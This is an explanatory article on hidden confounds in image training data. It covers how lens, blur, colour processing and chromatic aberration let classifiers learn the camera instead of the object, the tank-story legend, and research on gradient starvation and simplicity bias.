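# Hidden confounds in image training data: how a classifier can learn the camera lens instead of the object, and how this can be found out

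## What a hidden confound in a photo collection is

A hidden confound in a photo collection is an unnoticed property of the photographs that correlates with the class label but is not what an image classifier should recognise. It can be the background, the weather, a ruler next to a skin lesion or the kind of lens on the camera. A classifier that relies on it can score well in its developers' tests and then fail on photographs from elsewhere. Researchers have studied the problem under names such as dataset bias, spurious correlation and shortcut learning.

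An image classifier is a program that takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs one of a fixed set of answers, such as "heron" or "pigeon". A process called training produces the rule that leads from the pixels to the answer, and no person has written or read that rule. The developer gathers photographs and attaches the right answer, called the label, to each. An algorithm then goes through the labelled photographs many times and adjusts the numbers inside the program, often millions of them, so that its outputs match the labels more and more often.

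A classifier might only memorize its training photographs. Developers therefore set aside part of the collection before training, usually at random, and measure the trained classifier's accuracy on this held-out test set. When the draw is random, that accuracy is a good estimate of accuracy on further photographs of the same kind. But any oddity in the collection will also appear in the test set, in about the same proportion.

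### Herons through a zoom lens, pigeons on a phone

Take an invented collection of 1,000 herons and 1,000 pigeons:

| | Zoom lens | Phone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herons | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Pigeons | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Even a careful collector can end up with a table like this. Herons keep their distance and pigeons walk right up to people, so photographers use different equipment for each.

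The rule "zoom lens means heron, phone means pigeon" ignores the bird, so its accuracy is the share of photos that follow the original habit of photographing herons with zoom lenses and pigeons with phones. In a held-out fifth of the collection, with 200 photos of each species, about 190 of the herons come from zoom lenses and about 190 of the pigeons from phones, so the rule is right on about 380 of 400 photos, or 95%. In a phone app, every new photo comes from a phone, so the rule always outputs "pigeon" and is right 50% of the time if users photograph the two birds equally often. The habit could also be reversed, for example in a town with tame herons in the park and pigeons high up on the cathedral. If 95% of the heron photos there come from phones and 95% of the pigeon photos from zoom lenses, the rule is right 5% of the time.

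Cramér's V puts a number on how strongly two categories go together, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (each fixes the other). The formula is

V = √( χ² / (n × (k − 1)) )

where n is the number of photos and k is the number of rows or of columns in the table, whichever is smaller. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the table is from one in which lens and bird have nothing to do with each other. For each cell, take the count one would expect in that case (row total times column total, divided by n), subtract it from the actual count, square the difference and divide by the expected count; then add up the cells. Here the expected count is 500 everywhere and every cell is off by 450. Each contributes 450²/500 = 405, so χ² is 1,620, and V = √(1,620/2,000) = √0.81 = 0.9.

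With two equally large classes and two equally common lens types, V is twice the accuracy of the lens rule, minus one, so a V of 0.9 corresponds to an accuracy of 95%. V is more useful for bigger tables, such as fifty species by twenty camera models, where no single rule is obvious. Because V describes only the photographs, a value of 0.9 means that a classifier could do well by identifying the lens, but doesn't show whether any particular classifier does so.

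In this collection, the lens type is the confound. A shortcut is a rule that a model learns from a confound, which works on the training data but fails where the confound and the label no longer go together. The 100 photos in the two small cells, the herons taken with phones and the pigeons taken through zoom lenses, are discordant photos, which means their lens or camera is not the usual one for their class. Though few, they matter because they are the only photos in the collection on which the lens rule and a true bird recogniser give different answers.

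*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy case with no discordant pictures. A small network learned to tell stars from moons in training pictures where every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. It easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People would classify by shape, but nothing in the pictures marks shape as the intended answer. In the heron collection, the discordant photos are evidence against the lens rule, though they lower its accuracy by only five points.

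The bird counts are made up, but a similar pattern appears in real photographs. Landecker (2014), in *Interpretable Machine Learning and Sparse Coding for Computer Vision*, noticed that in a well-known set of 1,200 professional photographs, many of the pictures with an animal had blurry backgrounds, while those without one tended to be sharp all over.

### Overfitting and wrong labels

A confound is a different fault from overfitting, though people often confuse the two. An overfitted rule works on the training photos but fails on new photos from the same collection. The extreme case is a lookup table that stores the label, heron or pigeon, for each of the 1,600 training photos. It scores 100% on those and about 50% on the 400 held-out photos. Held-out photos are meant to reveal overfitting, and they do, but the lens rule passes the same test with 95%. According to Geirhos and colleagues,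 a shortcut shows up only on test pictures that differ systematically from the training pictures.

More data, the usual remedy for overfitting, does not help either. With twenty thousand photos of herons and twenty thousand of pigeons from the same photographers, the split would still be 95 to 5 and V would still be 0.9.

Label noise is harder to distinguish from a confound by score alone. Suppose a classifier recognises both birds perfectly, but 5% of the labels in the test set are wrong. It will score 95%, the same as the lens rule on flawless labels. The difference shows in the photos counted as mistakes, which are herons mislabelled as pigeons in the case of label noise, but correctly labelled discordant photos in the case of the lens rule. The two faults can also occur together. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes incorrect or inconsistent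 labelling as related to contextual bias, in which things other than the target object appear more often in one class than in another. If a volunteer labels every small grey bird in a phone picture as a pigeon, the labelling errors correlate with the camera and strengthen the confound.

### When a correlated cue is fair evidence

Many correlations are neither causal nor harmful. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. The moon drives both, so changing the tide would not change the light, which makes the correlation spurious in the statistical sense. Someone could still predict the tides reasonably well from the brightness of the night, and could continue to do so.

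The statistical definition therefore doesn't help much with herons. If people use zoom lenses because herons are shy, the bird affects the choice of lens, so the link between them isn't spurious in the statistical sense. The link is still a problem because it depends on photographers' habits and the price of equipment, and it could disappear with the next generation of phones.

Of the 287 machine learning papers that Bell and Wang examined, only 12 relied on a causal definition of a spurious correlation. The more common objections were that the correlation does not carry over to new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80), or is not something a human would use (53). A paper could count under several of these. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness mostly reflects what the developer wants and is rarely a property of the data.

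Applying these standards to the water behind a heron can give different results. Water is not part of the bird, so by the standard of relevance it should not count, and the designers of Waterbirds, a widely used test set, assumed as much about backgrounds. But birdwatchers use habitat all the time, so a classifier that uses it is doing something people also do. Relevance also depends on which labels a dataset includes. Bell and Wang discuss a picture from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in which a person holds up a fish. The person is irrelevant only because the list of labels includes the fish, a tench, but not "angler" or "person". Whether a correlation carries over to new data depends on the new photographs, since no correlation survives in every conceivable set, and Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely specify which sets they have in mind.

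A zoom lens is 19 times as common among the herons in the table as among the pigeons. Suppose that water appears in 80% of the heron photos and 10% of the pigeon photos, which makes it 8 times as common. If the cues are independent within each species, the right way to combine them is to multiply these ratios. For a heron in a dry field, shape and plumage might favour "heron" by 10 to 1. The missing water counts against "heron" by 90 to 20, or 4.5 to 1, so the combined evidence still favours it by a little over 2 to 1. But if the photo comes from a phone, that alone counts against "heron" by 19 to 1, which outweighs the shape and plumage even before the missing water is counted.

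Whether a cue is legitimate depends on what the classifier is for. The weights on the lens and on water are both correct for the collection. In the phone app, the lens should have no weight, since every photo comes from a phone. Water is still fair evidence there, because herons will go on fishing in it. But an ecologist who wants to know whether herons have begun to nest away from water should not use a classifier that treats water as a sign of a heron.

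Backgrounds affect the accuracy of current kinds of model. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* tests CLIP models, which learn from captioned images from the web, on photographs of the same kinds of animal against different backgrounds. When the background changed, accuracy dropped markedly for CLIP models of various designs and training sets, and much less for models trained on ImageNet. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CLIP, because the researchers chose pairs of backgrounds on which a CLIP model did badly.

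A medical example is harder to judge. Dermatologists tend to lay a ruler next to a lesion that worries them, and according to press reports, one skin cancer classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the essayist Gwern doubts that this is necessarily a flaw, because the ruler is evidence of a doctor's suspicion and dermatologists will keep measuring lesions. He makes a similar point about the purple ink with which some doctors mark suspicious spots, and suggests a field trial in several hospitals to find out whether accuracy suffers. His view seems right for a tool that doctors use on their own pictures. But a picture that a patient takes at home has no ruler to indicate a doctor's suspicion, so a classifier that relies on this cue could do real harm.

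### The tank story

The title of Gwern's essay refers to the most famous confound. In the usual telling, which *Detecting Tanks* (2015) reproduces, the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photos of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, then trained the network on half of each. It classified the other half perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

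The tank story illustrates the problem well. The held-out photos rule out overfitting, and only photos from a different source reveal the shortcut. *Inductive ambiguity* uses the story to point out that the same labelled photos fit several concepts, such as tanks, cloudy days or dim pictures, and that a person would probably ask which one was meant.

The tank story probably never happened. Gwern collected versions going back to 1992 and found that they disagree on nearly everything: the decade, the army, whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and whether anyone noticed the problem within hours or only in the field. In a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, the weather is reversed, with the tanks in sunshine. In the version told by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the cause was two rolls of film developed differently, so the confound would be the photography and not the weather.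 The citations lead back to Dreyfus or to no source at all. *Detecting Tanks* adds that even early tellers called the story a legend, and that no one has come forward to correct the record.

The tank story probably began with a question at a conference. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk, about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks, and suggesting that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed this. Gwern connects the talk with work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a paper in 1964 on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Their method reduced the photographs to black and white in a way that should have removed overall brightness, and Kanal later recalled that it worked so well that the Army classified the final reports. Because those reports were secret, some slight doubt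 remains.

Gwern also thinks the story exaggerates the danger. He accepts that dataset bias is real, but developers now routinely even out brightness, train on artificially lightened and darkened copies, and start from networks already trained on a million varied photographs. A car classifier trained on ImageNet fell from 57% to 36% when researchers tested it on another collection, which is bad but far from useless. He argues that if the problem were both serious and common, people would have many real failures to cite and would not need a fable.

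Two pieces of evidence count against this, and the first is in Gwern's own list. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had student workers photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol. They worked one box at a time, so they photographed one class at a time. Different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days, and the classifier learned the bubbles. Its performance was "surprisingly good", but a saliency map, a picture that marks the pixels an explanation method identifies as responsible for an answer, showed that it was ignoring the insects.

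The other is a deliberate reconstruction. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, gathered pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days and trained a CLIP model further on them. The model separated the training pictures perfectly. The separation broke down on pictures with less of this bias, and they attribute the failure to brightness. They were advertising their company's remedy and showed a sample of 30 pictures instead of an accuracy figure. Still, the result suggests that even a large pretrained model can learn a confound as simple as brightness.

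Neither case shows how common such failures are. Gwern's argument from the shortage of known examples is weaker than it looks, because a confound that the held-out test doesn't reveal becomes known only if somebody looks for it or the classifier fails where people can see it. He answers that a system in regular use produces counterexamples as its mistakes accumulate. That works for a bird app, whose users can see the bird in front of them, but less well for a system whose answers nobody checks.

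## What lenses and cameras leave in a picture

Cameras record the lens and its settings in the image file as EXIF metadata, but most classifiers receive only the pixels. They can therefore use the lens as a cue only if it leaves traces in the pixels. Pixels contain acquisition traces, which come from taking the photo, and processing traces, which come from later steps such as sharpening, compression or resizing. Some of this processing happens inside the camera, before the photographer sees the picture.

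Many networks take in pictures only 224 pixels wide. A 12-megapixel photo is about 4,000 pixels wide, so shrinking it to that size merges each block of roughly 18 by 18 pixels into one. This removes most of the fine traces left by the lens and camera, but coarse traces survive.

| Trace | Can a person see it? | Where is it? | Does it survive shrinking to 224 pixels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Yes, in close-ups | Whole picture | Yes |
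| Background blur | Yes | Wherever the scene is out of focus | Yes, if the blur is wide enough |
| Radial distortion | Only where lines should be straight | Grows towards the frame's edges | Yes |
| Vignetting | When strong | Edges and corners | Yes |
| Chromatic aberration | Rarely, when zoomed in | Along contours, mostly far from the centre | Mostly not |
| Sensor noise | In dim photos | Everywhere | Mostly not |
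| Colour and tone processing | As a general look | Everywhere | Yes |
| Sharpening | Sometimes, as halos | Along contours and in fine texture | Mostly not |
| JPEG compression | When heavy | Everywhere, in a grid of small blocks | Not if it came before the shrinking |

The last column assumes that software shrinks the whole photo by averaging its pixels. A network that receives pieces cut out at full size also gets the fine traces. Some camera traces may survive even at 224 pixels. *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (Jackson, Bonner and colleagues, 2020) found that networks could still recognise the camera at that size, but the images were shrunk from cut-outs 1,024 pixels wide, a much milder reduction than shrinking a whole photo.

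### Distance sets the perspective

Perspective, the relative size of near and far things in a picture, depends on where the camera stands. People often mistakenly credit long lenses with "flattening" a scene, so that far things look large beside near ones. Focal length determines the angle of view, which is how much of the scene fits on the sensor. If someone takes a phone photo and a zoom photo from the same spot and crops the phone photo to the same view, the two have identical perspective.

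Forensic anthropologists sometimes lay a photo of a skull over a photo of a missing person's face, and have to match the camera distance. *Craniofacial superimposition* (Stephan, Healy and colleagues, 2022) shows one face photographed with the same zoom lens from 0.5 m and from 2 m. In the closer picture, the eyes and nose are larger relative to the rest of the face. Distance also determines which parts of a rounded surface form its outline, and therefore how much of the ears and the sides of the face is visible.

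The effect can be calculated, because an object's size in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera. Suppose a bird faces the camera with its tail 20 cm behind its bill. A camera 2 m from the bill magnifies it 10% more than the tail (2.2/2.0). At 8 m, the difference is 2.5%. Stephan and colleagues report that the camera's distance can be estimated from a photo of a face, with a measurable error, although some forensic practitioners called this impossible.

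"Zoom lens" in the heron table therefore stands for several differences at once. The photographer stood far away, framed a narrow part of the marsh, and probably used a larger sensor and a wider lens opening than a phone has. A classifier that can tell the zoom photos from the phone photos might be using any of these differences. Giving the heron photographers phones with a telephoto camera would remove the differences in sensor and colour, but the photographers would still stand 8 m away.

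### How much a lens blurs the background

A lens brings only one distance into sharp focus. A point nearer or farther away spreads into a small disc on the sensor, and overlapping discs make up the blur. For a very distant background, the diameter of the disc is

c = f² / (N(s − f))

where f is the focal length, s is the distance in focus, and N is the f-number, which is the focal length divided by the width of the lens opening. A low f-number therefore means a wide opening.

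On a full-frame camera, whose sensor is 36 mm wide, a 50 mm lens at f/4 focused on a bird 2 m away blurs a distant background point into a disc of diameter c = 50²/(4 × 1,950) = 0.32 mm. A 200 mm lens at f/4 focused on a bird 8 m away gives c = 200²/(4 × 7,800) = 1.28 mm. Both lenses reproduce the bird at 1/39 of its real size, so it fills the same part of the frame. When the frame is resized to 224 pixels wide, each millimetre of sensor becomes about 6.2 pixels, and the discs are about 2 and 8 pixels across. A person would notice the difference, and a network could easily detect it.

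The formula can also be written as c = (f/N) × f/(s − f), which is the width of the lens opening times the magnification. When the bird is the same size in the picture, the blur depends only on the opening, which is 12.5 mm wide for the shorter lens and 50 mm for the longer one. Phones blur so little because their lens openings are small. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) gives the size of a typical phone sensor as roughly 5 by 4 mm. On that sensor, a 7 mm lens frames the bird at 2 m about as the 50 mm lens does on the larger camera. Even at f/1.8, its opening is less than 4 mm wide, and the disc is about 0.6 of a pixel across in the shrunken picture.

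Blur discs are smaller when the background is closer to the bird. For a background at distance d from the camera, the general formula multiplies c by (d − s)/d. *AnyBokeh* (2026) uses this formula to edit blur in finished photos. With a hedge 10 m behind the bird, the discs shrink to about 1.7 pixels for the 50 mm lens and 4.4 for the 200 mm lens. With reeds 1 m behind the bird, they are almost the same size, at 0.7 and 0.9 pixels. Background blur therefore distinguishes the long lens in open country, but not reliably when the bird sits in front of a wall or a bush.

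Phones also imitate the blur. In portrait mode, software estimates which parts of the scene are far away and blurs them. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025) describes a faint pattern that the iPhone's version leaves behind. The researchers sent 48 portrait-mode photos and 46 ordinary ones through WhatsApp, which by default shrinks them from 12 megapixels to 2 and compresses them. Their detector still separated the two groups perfectly. It began to fail when pictures were reduced to a quarter of their original width and compressed further, and did worse at a tenth. A picture 224 pixels wide is about an eighteenth of the original width, so a network given such pictures would receive the artificial blur but probably not the pattern that distinguishes it from real blur.

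### Bent lines, dark corners and coloured fringes

Radial distortion moves points towards or away from the centre of the picture, and points farther from the centre move more. In a simple model, a point at distance r from the centre moves to r(1 + kr²), where k is positive for some lenses and negative for others. If k is 0.02 and r is 1 at the side of the frame, a point there moves by 2%. In a shrunken picture with 112 pixels between the centre and the side, that is about 2 pixels. The shift therefore survives shrinking, but a photo of a marsh may have no straight lines to make it visible. Distortion can identify a model of camera, as Jackson and colleagues note, but not an individual camera.

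Vignetting is a loss of brightness towards the edges of the frame, caused by less light reaching the outer parts of the sensor. According to Delbracio and colleagues, the manufacturer measures this loss in the factory and stores a map of corrections, which the camera adjusts slightly for each photo. The remaining vignetting is usually too weak to see, but it varies so smoothly across the frame that shrinking the picture barely changes it.

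Chromatic aberration occurs because glass bends different colours of light by different amounts. In lateral chromatic aberration, the colours form images of slightly different sizes. The green image is often a little smaller than the red and blue ones, so green and magenta fringes appear along contours. These fringes point towards or away from the centre of the picture, where they are absent, and are widest near the edges. In longitudinal chromatic aberration, the colours focus at different depths, so one colour is blurrier than another. Good modern lenses and correction software remove most of both kinds. A fringe 2 pixels wide in a 4,000-pixel photo is only about a tenth of a pixel wide once the photo is shrunk to 224 pixels.

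### From the sensor to the file

The sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells, usually one per pixel, and it adds noise. Some of the noise is random, because light arrives in separate particles and heat disturbs the electronics. Phone pictures have more of this noise than pictures from larger cameras. Delbracio and colleagues estimate that a phone's small opening collects about a hundredth of the light that a typical single-lens reflex camera does. The phone therefore has to amplify the signal, which amplifies the noise too. Averaging 320 pixels into one reduces random noise by a factor of about 18, the square root of 320, so little of it reaches a network whose input is 224 pixels wide.

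The camera's processor then turns the raw readings into a picture. Each cell sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. The processor fills in the other two from neighbouring cells, so two thirds of the colour values in a photo are estimates. This step is called demosaicing. Demosaicing methods differ between makers and leave regular patterns at the scale of single pixels.

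Next the processor corrects for the colour of the light, then adjusts the colours to the camera maker's taste, using tables tuned by specialists. Delbracio and colleagues report that some makers sell the same camera with different tables in different regions, so that colours are slightly more vivid in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. Another table compresses the sensor's 1,024 to 16,384 levels of brightness into 256 or 1,024 levels in the finished picture. These choices affect every pixel, and their effects remain however much the picture is shrunk. People can see the effects without recognising that the camera caused them, because in a single photo a greener marsh looks much the same as a marsh taken with a camera that favours green.

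Noise reduction smooths fine texture, and sharpening exaggerates edges, sometimes leaving a visible halo. Many phones also take a burst of frames and merge them. Google's HDR+, an early example, merges two to eight. As a result, a phone photo can be smoother than you would expect from its small sensor.

Finally, the camera compresses the picture, typically as a JPEG. This format divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds off the amount of each pattern. Cameras and programs round differently. *Evaluating Deep Learning and Traditional Approaches Used in Source Camera Identification* (2025) notes that the traces this leaves can identify where a picture came from, particularly when the metadata is gone.

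After shrinking, each original JPEG block is less than half a pixel wide. But people who prepare a dataset often save the small pictures as JPEGs again, which adds a new block grid at the size the network receives. This is harmless if they process every picture the same way. But if the heron photos came from one website and the pigeon photos from another, and the sites had already shrunk and compressed them differently, that difference could be a confound regardless of the cameras.

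### How investigators identify a camera

Investigators have studied these traces for more than two decades to work out which camera took a photo. Their methods use lens faults, colour fringes, demosaicing patterns and sensor noise, according to *Using Wavelet Domain Fingerprints to Improve Source Camera Identification* (2025). To identify an individual camera, they usually use a part of the noise that stays the same from photo to photo. Small manufacturing flaws make each cell on a sensor respond slightly too strongly or too weakly to light, always by the same percentage. The pattern of these errors, called photo response non-uniformity (PRNU), serves as the sensor's fingerprint.

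To estimate the fingerprint, an investigator collects a set of photos from the camera and runs a noise-removal program on each. Subtracting the cleaned photo D from the original leaves a residue R, which holds the fingerprint along with random noise and remnants of the scene. The estimate for each pixel is

K = Σ(R × D) / Σ(D²)

with the sums running over all the photos. If a cell's error is a fixed percentage, its residue should be that percentage of D, and the formula finds the percentage that fits best. Bright photos count for more, since the error shows more clearly in them. The random noise and the scenes differ from photo to photo and largely cancel out.

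The investigator then computes the residue of the questioned photo and compares how well it matches the fingerprint when the two are aligned with how well it matches when one is shifted. A high ratio of the aligned match to the shifted match suggests that the same camera took the photo. The comparison depends on exact pixel positions, so shrinking the photo severely weakens the test.

Modern phones are harder to identify by the fingerprints their cameras leave in pictures. In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) tested 30 recent phones from Apple, Samsung and Google, comparing each phone only with others of the same model and software version. The scores for the right phone and for wrong ones overlapped in every group, and for the iPhone 17 Pro Max they were very similar. The cause was a component shared by the fingerprints of all phones of the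 same model. When the researchers subtracted the average score against the other phones in the group, they identified the right phone more often, especially among the iPhones. Some groups had only two phones, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The common component is a nuisance for an investigator, but in a large photo collection it is more worrying than the individual fingerprint. If thousands of people contributed pigeon photos, no single sensor's pattern will be strongly associated with pigeons, but a pattern common to one popular camera model might be. The individual fingerprint becomes a danger when a few cameras supplied most of a class, for instance when one keen birdwatcher took half of the heron photos.

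A network trained to identify cameras can make the reverse mistake, learning what the cameras' owners like to photograph instead of how to recognise the cameras themselves. *PRNU-Bench* (2025), a collection of photos for comparing identification methods, therefore heavily penalises methods that rely on image content.

### The patch puzzle

Forensic methods look for camera traces on purpose. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) describe the best-known case of a network finding one by accident. They wanted a network to learn about objects from unlabelled photographs, so they trained it to predict how two patches of the same photo were positioned. Each patch was a square 96 pixels wide, and the second came from one of the eight positions around the first in a 3×3 grid. Guessing would give the right position 12.5% of the time.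 A network that has learned what cats look like can do better if, for example, one patch shows a cat's eye and the other its ear.

The researchers expected shortcuts and tried to block them. A line or texture that crosses the border between two patches shows how the patches fit together, so the researchers left a gap of 48 pixels, about half the width of a patch. Long straight lines might still continue across the gap, so they also shifted each patch randomly by up to 7 pixels in each direction.

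They then looked at which patches the network treated as similar. It matched some patches with others from the same position in different photos, regardless of what they showed. The researchers traced this, unexpectedly, to chromatic aberration. The direction and width of the green and magenta fringes it produces depend on where a patch was relative to the centre of the lens, so a network can use them to locate both patches and work out their relative position without recognising anything in the photo.

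As a check, Doersch and colleagues trained another network to estimate the position of a single patch in its photo. It wasn't very accurate overall, but on the 10% of photos where it did best, its average error was 0.255, against 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Selecting the best tenth exaggerates the network's accuracy, so a better comparison is with the same test after the researchers had removed the colour difference between green and magenta. The error on the best tenth then rose to 0.321, which took away more than half of the advantage over guessing. The remaining advantage may have come from vignetting, or from photographers' habits such as keeping the sky at the top.

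The researchers removed the colour difference with a method they called projection. For a pixel with red, green and blue values R, G and B, it multiplies (−1, 2, −1) by (2G − R − B)/6 and subtracts the result from the pixel. A greenish pixel of (100, 160, 100) becomes a grey one of (120, 120, 120). The method preserves differences between red and blue, and the change is almost unnoticeable in their example photo.

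They also tried a cruder remedy, which was to keep one randomly chosen colour channel in each patch and replace the other two with faint noise. This left no colour difference to measure. The two remedies worked about equally well. After further training to find objects in photos, the network scored 45.7 out of 100 with projection and 46.3 with dropped colours. A network that started from scratch scored 39.8, so the first network had learned something about objects from the puzzle.

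Both remedies discard colour that could help in recognising objects. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) proposed a milder remedy that separates brightness from colour and blurs only the colour. This hides the fringes but keeps contours sharp and preserves at least some colour patterns. It also suits human eyes, which see fine detail much less well in colour than in brightness.

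Doersch and colleagues shrank the photos only mildly before cutting the patches, to between 150,000 and 450,000 pixels each, or about 470 to 820 pixels wide for a photo of ordinary proportions. Their result shows that a network can learn to use fringes too faint for most people to notice, but it doesn't show that fringes matter to a classifier that receives the whole scene at 224 pixels wide.

### What a crop gives away

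Van Hoorick and Vondrick studied the shortcut in *Dissecting Image Crops* (2021). They trained a network on about 700,000 Flickr photos to predict which of 16 grid cells in a photo a small patch came from. It was right about 21% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. It did best on finely detailed photos with visible fringes, and its predictions were uncertain for blurry photos from expensive cameras.

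To test whether the fringes were responsible, they shrank the green channel of the test photos slightly towards the centre, as many lenses do. This made the network considerably more accurate. Adding artificial vignetting also improved accuracy. Colour was not the only cue, because the network was still right 15% of the time on grey versions of the photos.

The researchers then cropped half the photos at random, keeping between 50% and 90% of the width, and trained networks to detect which ones had been cropped. They resized all the photos to random widths so that size alone couldn't reveal a crop. A network that combined small patches with a thumbnail of the whole picture was right 86% of the time. Sixteen people who judged a hundred photos were right 67% of the time.

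With the thumbnail alone, the answer was right 79% of the time, although at 224 by 149 pixels the thumbnail was probably too small to show any fringes. It could still show composition, such as a face cut in half at the edge of the frame, which photographers usually avoid. On pictures of smooth, blank walls, which have neither composition nor detail, the combined network was right only half the time, no better than chance.

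Cropping is another habit that could correlate with a class. People crop photos of distant birds to make the bird larger, but have less reason to crop a photo of a pigeon at their feet. The fringes in an uncropped photo are arranged around its middle, but if someone crops a heron out of the corner of a wider photo, the remaining fringes all lie in roughly the same direction.

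## Why a network learns the camera instead of the object

Lenses and cameras leave traces in nearly every photograph, but many of these traces never affect a classifier. During training, a network can learn to use a trace as a shortcut whenever the trace predicts the label, and this is more likely if the trace is easier to learn than the object.

### Training only counts errors

A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and training reduces a penalty called the loss. For a single photo the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.05 when p is 0.95, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 3.0 when p is 0.05. The training algorithm, gradient descent, adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. The loss depends only on p, not on how the network arrived at it, so any property of the pixels that helps predict the label will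 lower the loss, whether it comes from the object or the lens.

In the invented collection of 2,000 photos, 95% of the herons come from zoom lenses and 95% of the pigeons from phones. A network that uses only the lens does best by giving each lens's usual species a probability of 0.95. This lowers its average loss from 0.69 to 0.20, a drop of about 70%.

Learning the lens rule also weakens the push towards learning the bird's shape. Each photo's push on the network during training is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. At the start, 1 − p is 0.5 for every photo, so if the bird's shape is equally clear in all 2,000, the total push towards using shape is 1,000. Once the network has learned the lens rule, the 1,900 ordinary photos contribute 0.05 each and the 100 discordant ones 0.95 each, for a total of 95 + 95 = 190. That is less than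 a fifth of the original push, and half of it comes from 5% of the photos. Without any discordant photos, the network could bring p close to 1 using the lens alone, and the push towards shape would nearly disappear.

Researchers call this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that it occurs in a simplified network with two cues of unequal strength. It also shows the effect in a network that separates two curved bands of points in a plane. When no straight line fits between the bands, the network uses both the horizontal and the vertical position of the points. When the bands are shifted slightly so that a straight line fits, it uses only the horizontal position. Longer training, a different training algorithm and several standard remedies for overfitting did not change this.

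### The easier cue comes first

If the first cue a network learns holds back the others, it matters which one comes first. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure how easy a cue is by counting the straight cuts needed to separate the classes with it. One cut is enough if one class always has high values and the other low ones, while classes that alternate in seven bands need six.

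In their best-known experiment, Shah and colleagues trained four common networks on 50,000 pictures, each of which joined a handwritten digit to a small photo. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to determine the label. Swapping the photo halves at random after training had no effect on the networks' answers. When the digits were shuffled instead, the networks could no longer tell the classes apart. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, could learn the harder photo cue when there was no digit. Trained on the photos alone, it told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

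Because the easy cue in that experiment was also a perfect one, Shah and colleagues built artificial data with one simple cue that was right 95% of the time and 49 complicated cues that were always right. Small networks still relied on the simple cue alone and reached about 95% on test data, even after an extensive search for better training settings. When the simple cue was removed, the same networks learned the complicated ones and scored 100%. The lens rule falls short of a perfect bird recogniser by the same five percentage points.

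These datasets are far cleaner than photographs, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the bias is as extreme in other data. The bias may also be avoidable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same digit-and-photo pictures and reports a method for finding networks that respond to the photo half.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how well a cue predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which it calls availability. In one test, each picture contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each indicated the class. A ResNet18 network tended to rely on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was the better predictor. If size matters in this way, a trace that covers the whole picture, such as the camera maker's colour processing, has an advantage over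 a small bird in the middle.

A network may easily detect patterns that are hard or impossible for a person to see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) reports that standard datasets are full of patterns that predict the label very well but mean nothing to people. A network may therefore detect a camera trace even when it is invisible to people.

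In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested cues that resemble camera traces. They took small photos of ten kinds of object, paired nine kinds with their own image fault (four types of noise and five types of blur), and left the tenth clean. This pairing held in 99% of the training photos. On test photos without the pairing, a network trained to name the object was right 21% of the time, compared with 80% after training on unpaired photos. The researchers then trained a network to name the fault instead, which made the object the confound. The pairing lowered this network's accuracy only from 99.8% to 98.6%. They conclude that a confound does harm only if it is easier to learn than the target.

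The order of learning supports this. When the fault was the confound, the loss on matching photos quickly fell to nearly zero, while the loss on discordant photos rose at first and fell later. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) found a similar order in Waterbirds, where the network's response to the background settled much faster than its response to the bird.

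A classifier does not always use a confound in its training data. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) describes a collection in which every picture of the peel of malta, a citrus fruit, was a small, low-resolution file. A classifier that had learned to associate poor quality with malta peel should have labelled degraded pictures of other waste as malta peel. Under strong compression or reduced resolution, one network never did so and another did so for only four pictures. Perhaps the peel itself was easy enough to recognise, although artificial degradation may also differ from whatever made the original files poor.

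### Shampoo bottles and five phones

The most direct evidence about cameras comes from the experiment by Jackson and colleagues. They had encountered the problem in an industrial project, where the photos of two classes came from different cameras, and then collected new photos to study it under controlled conditions.

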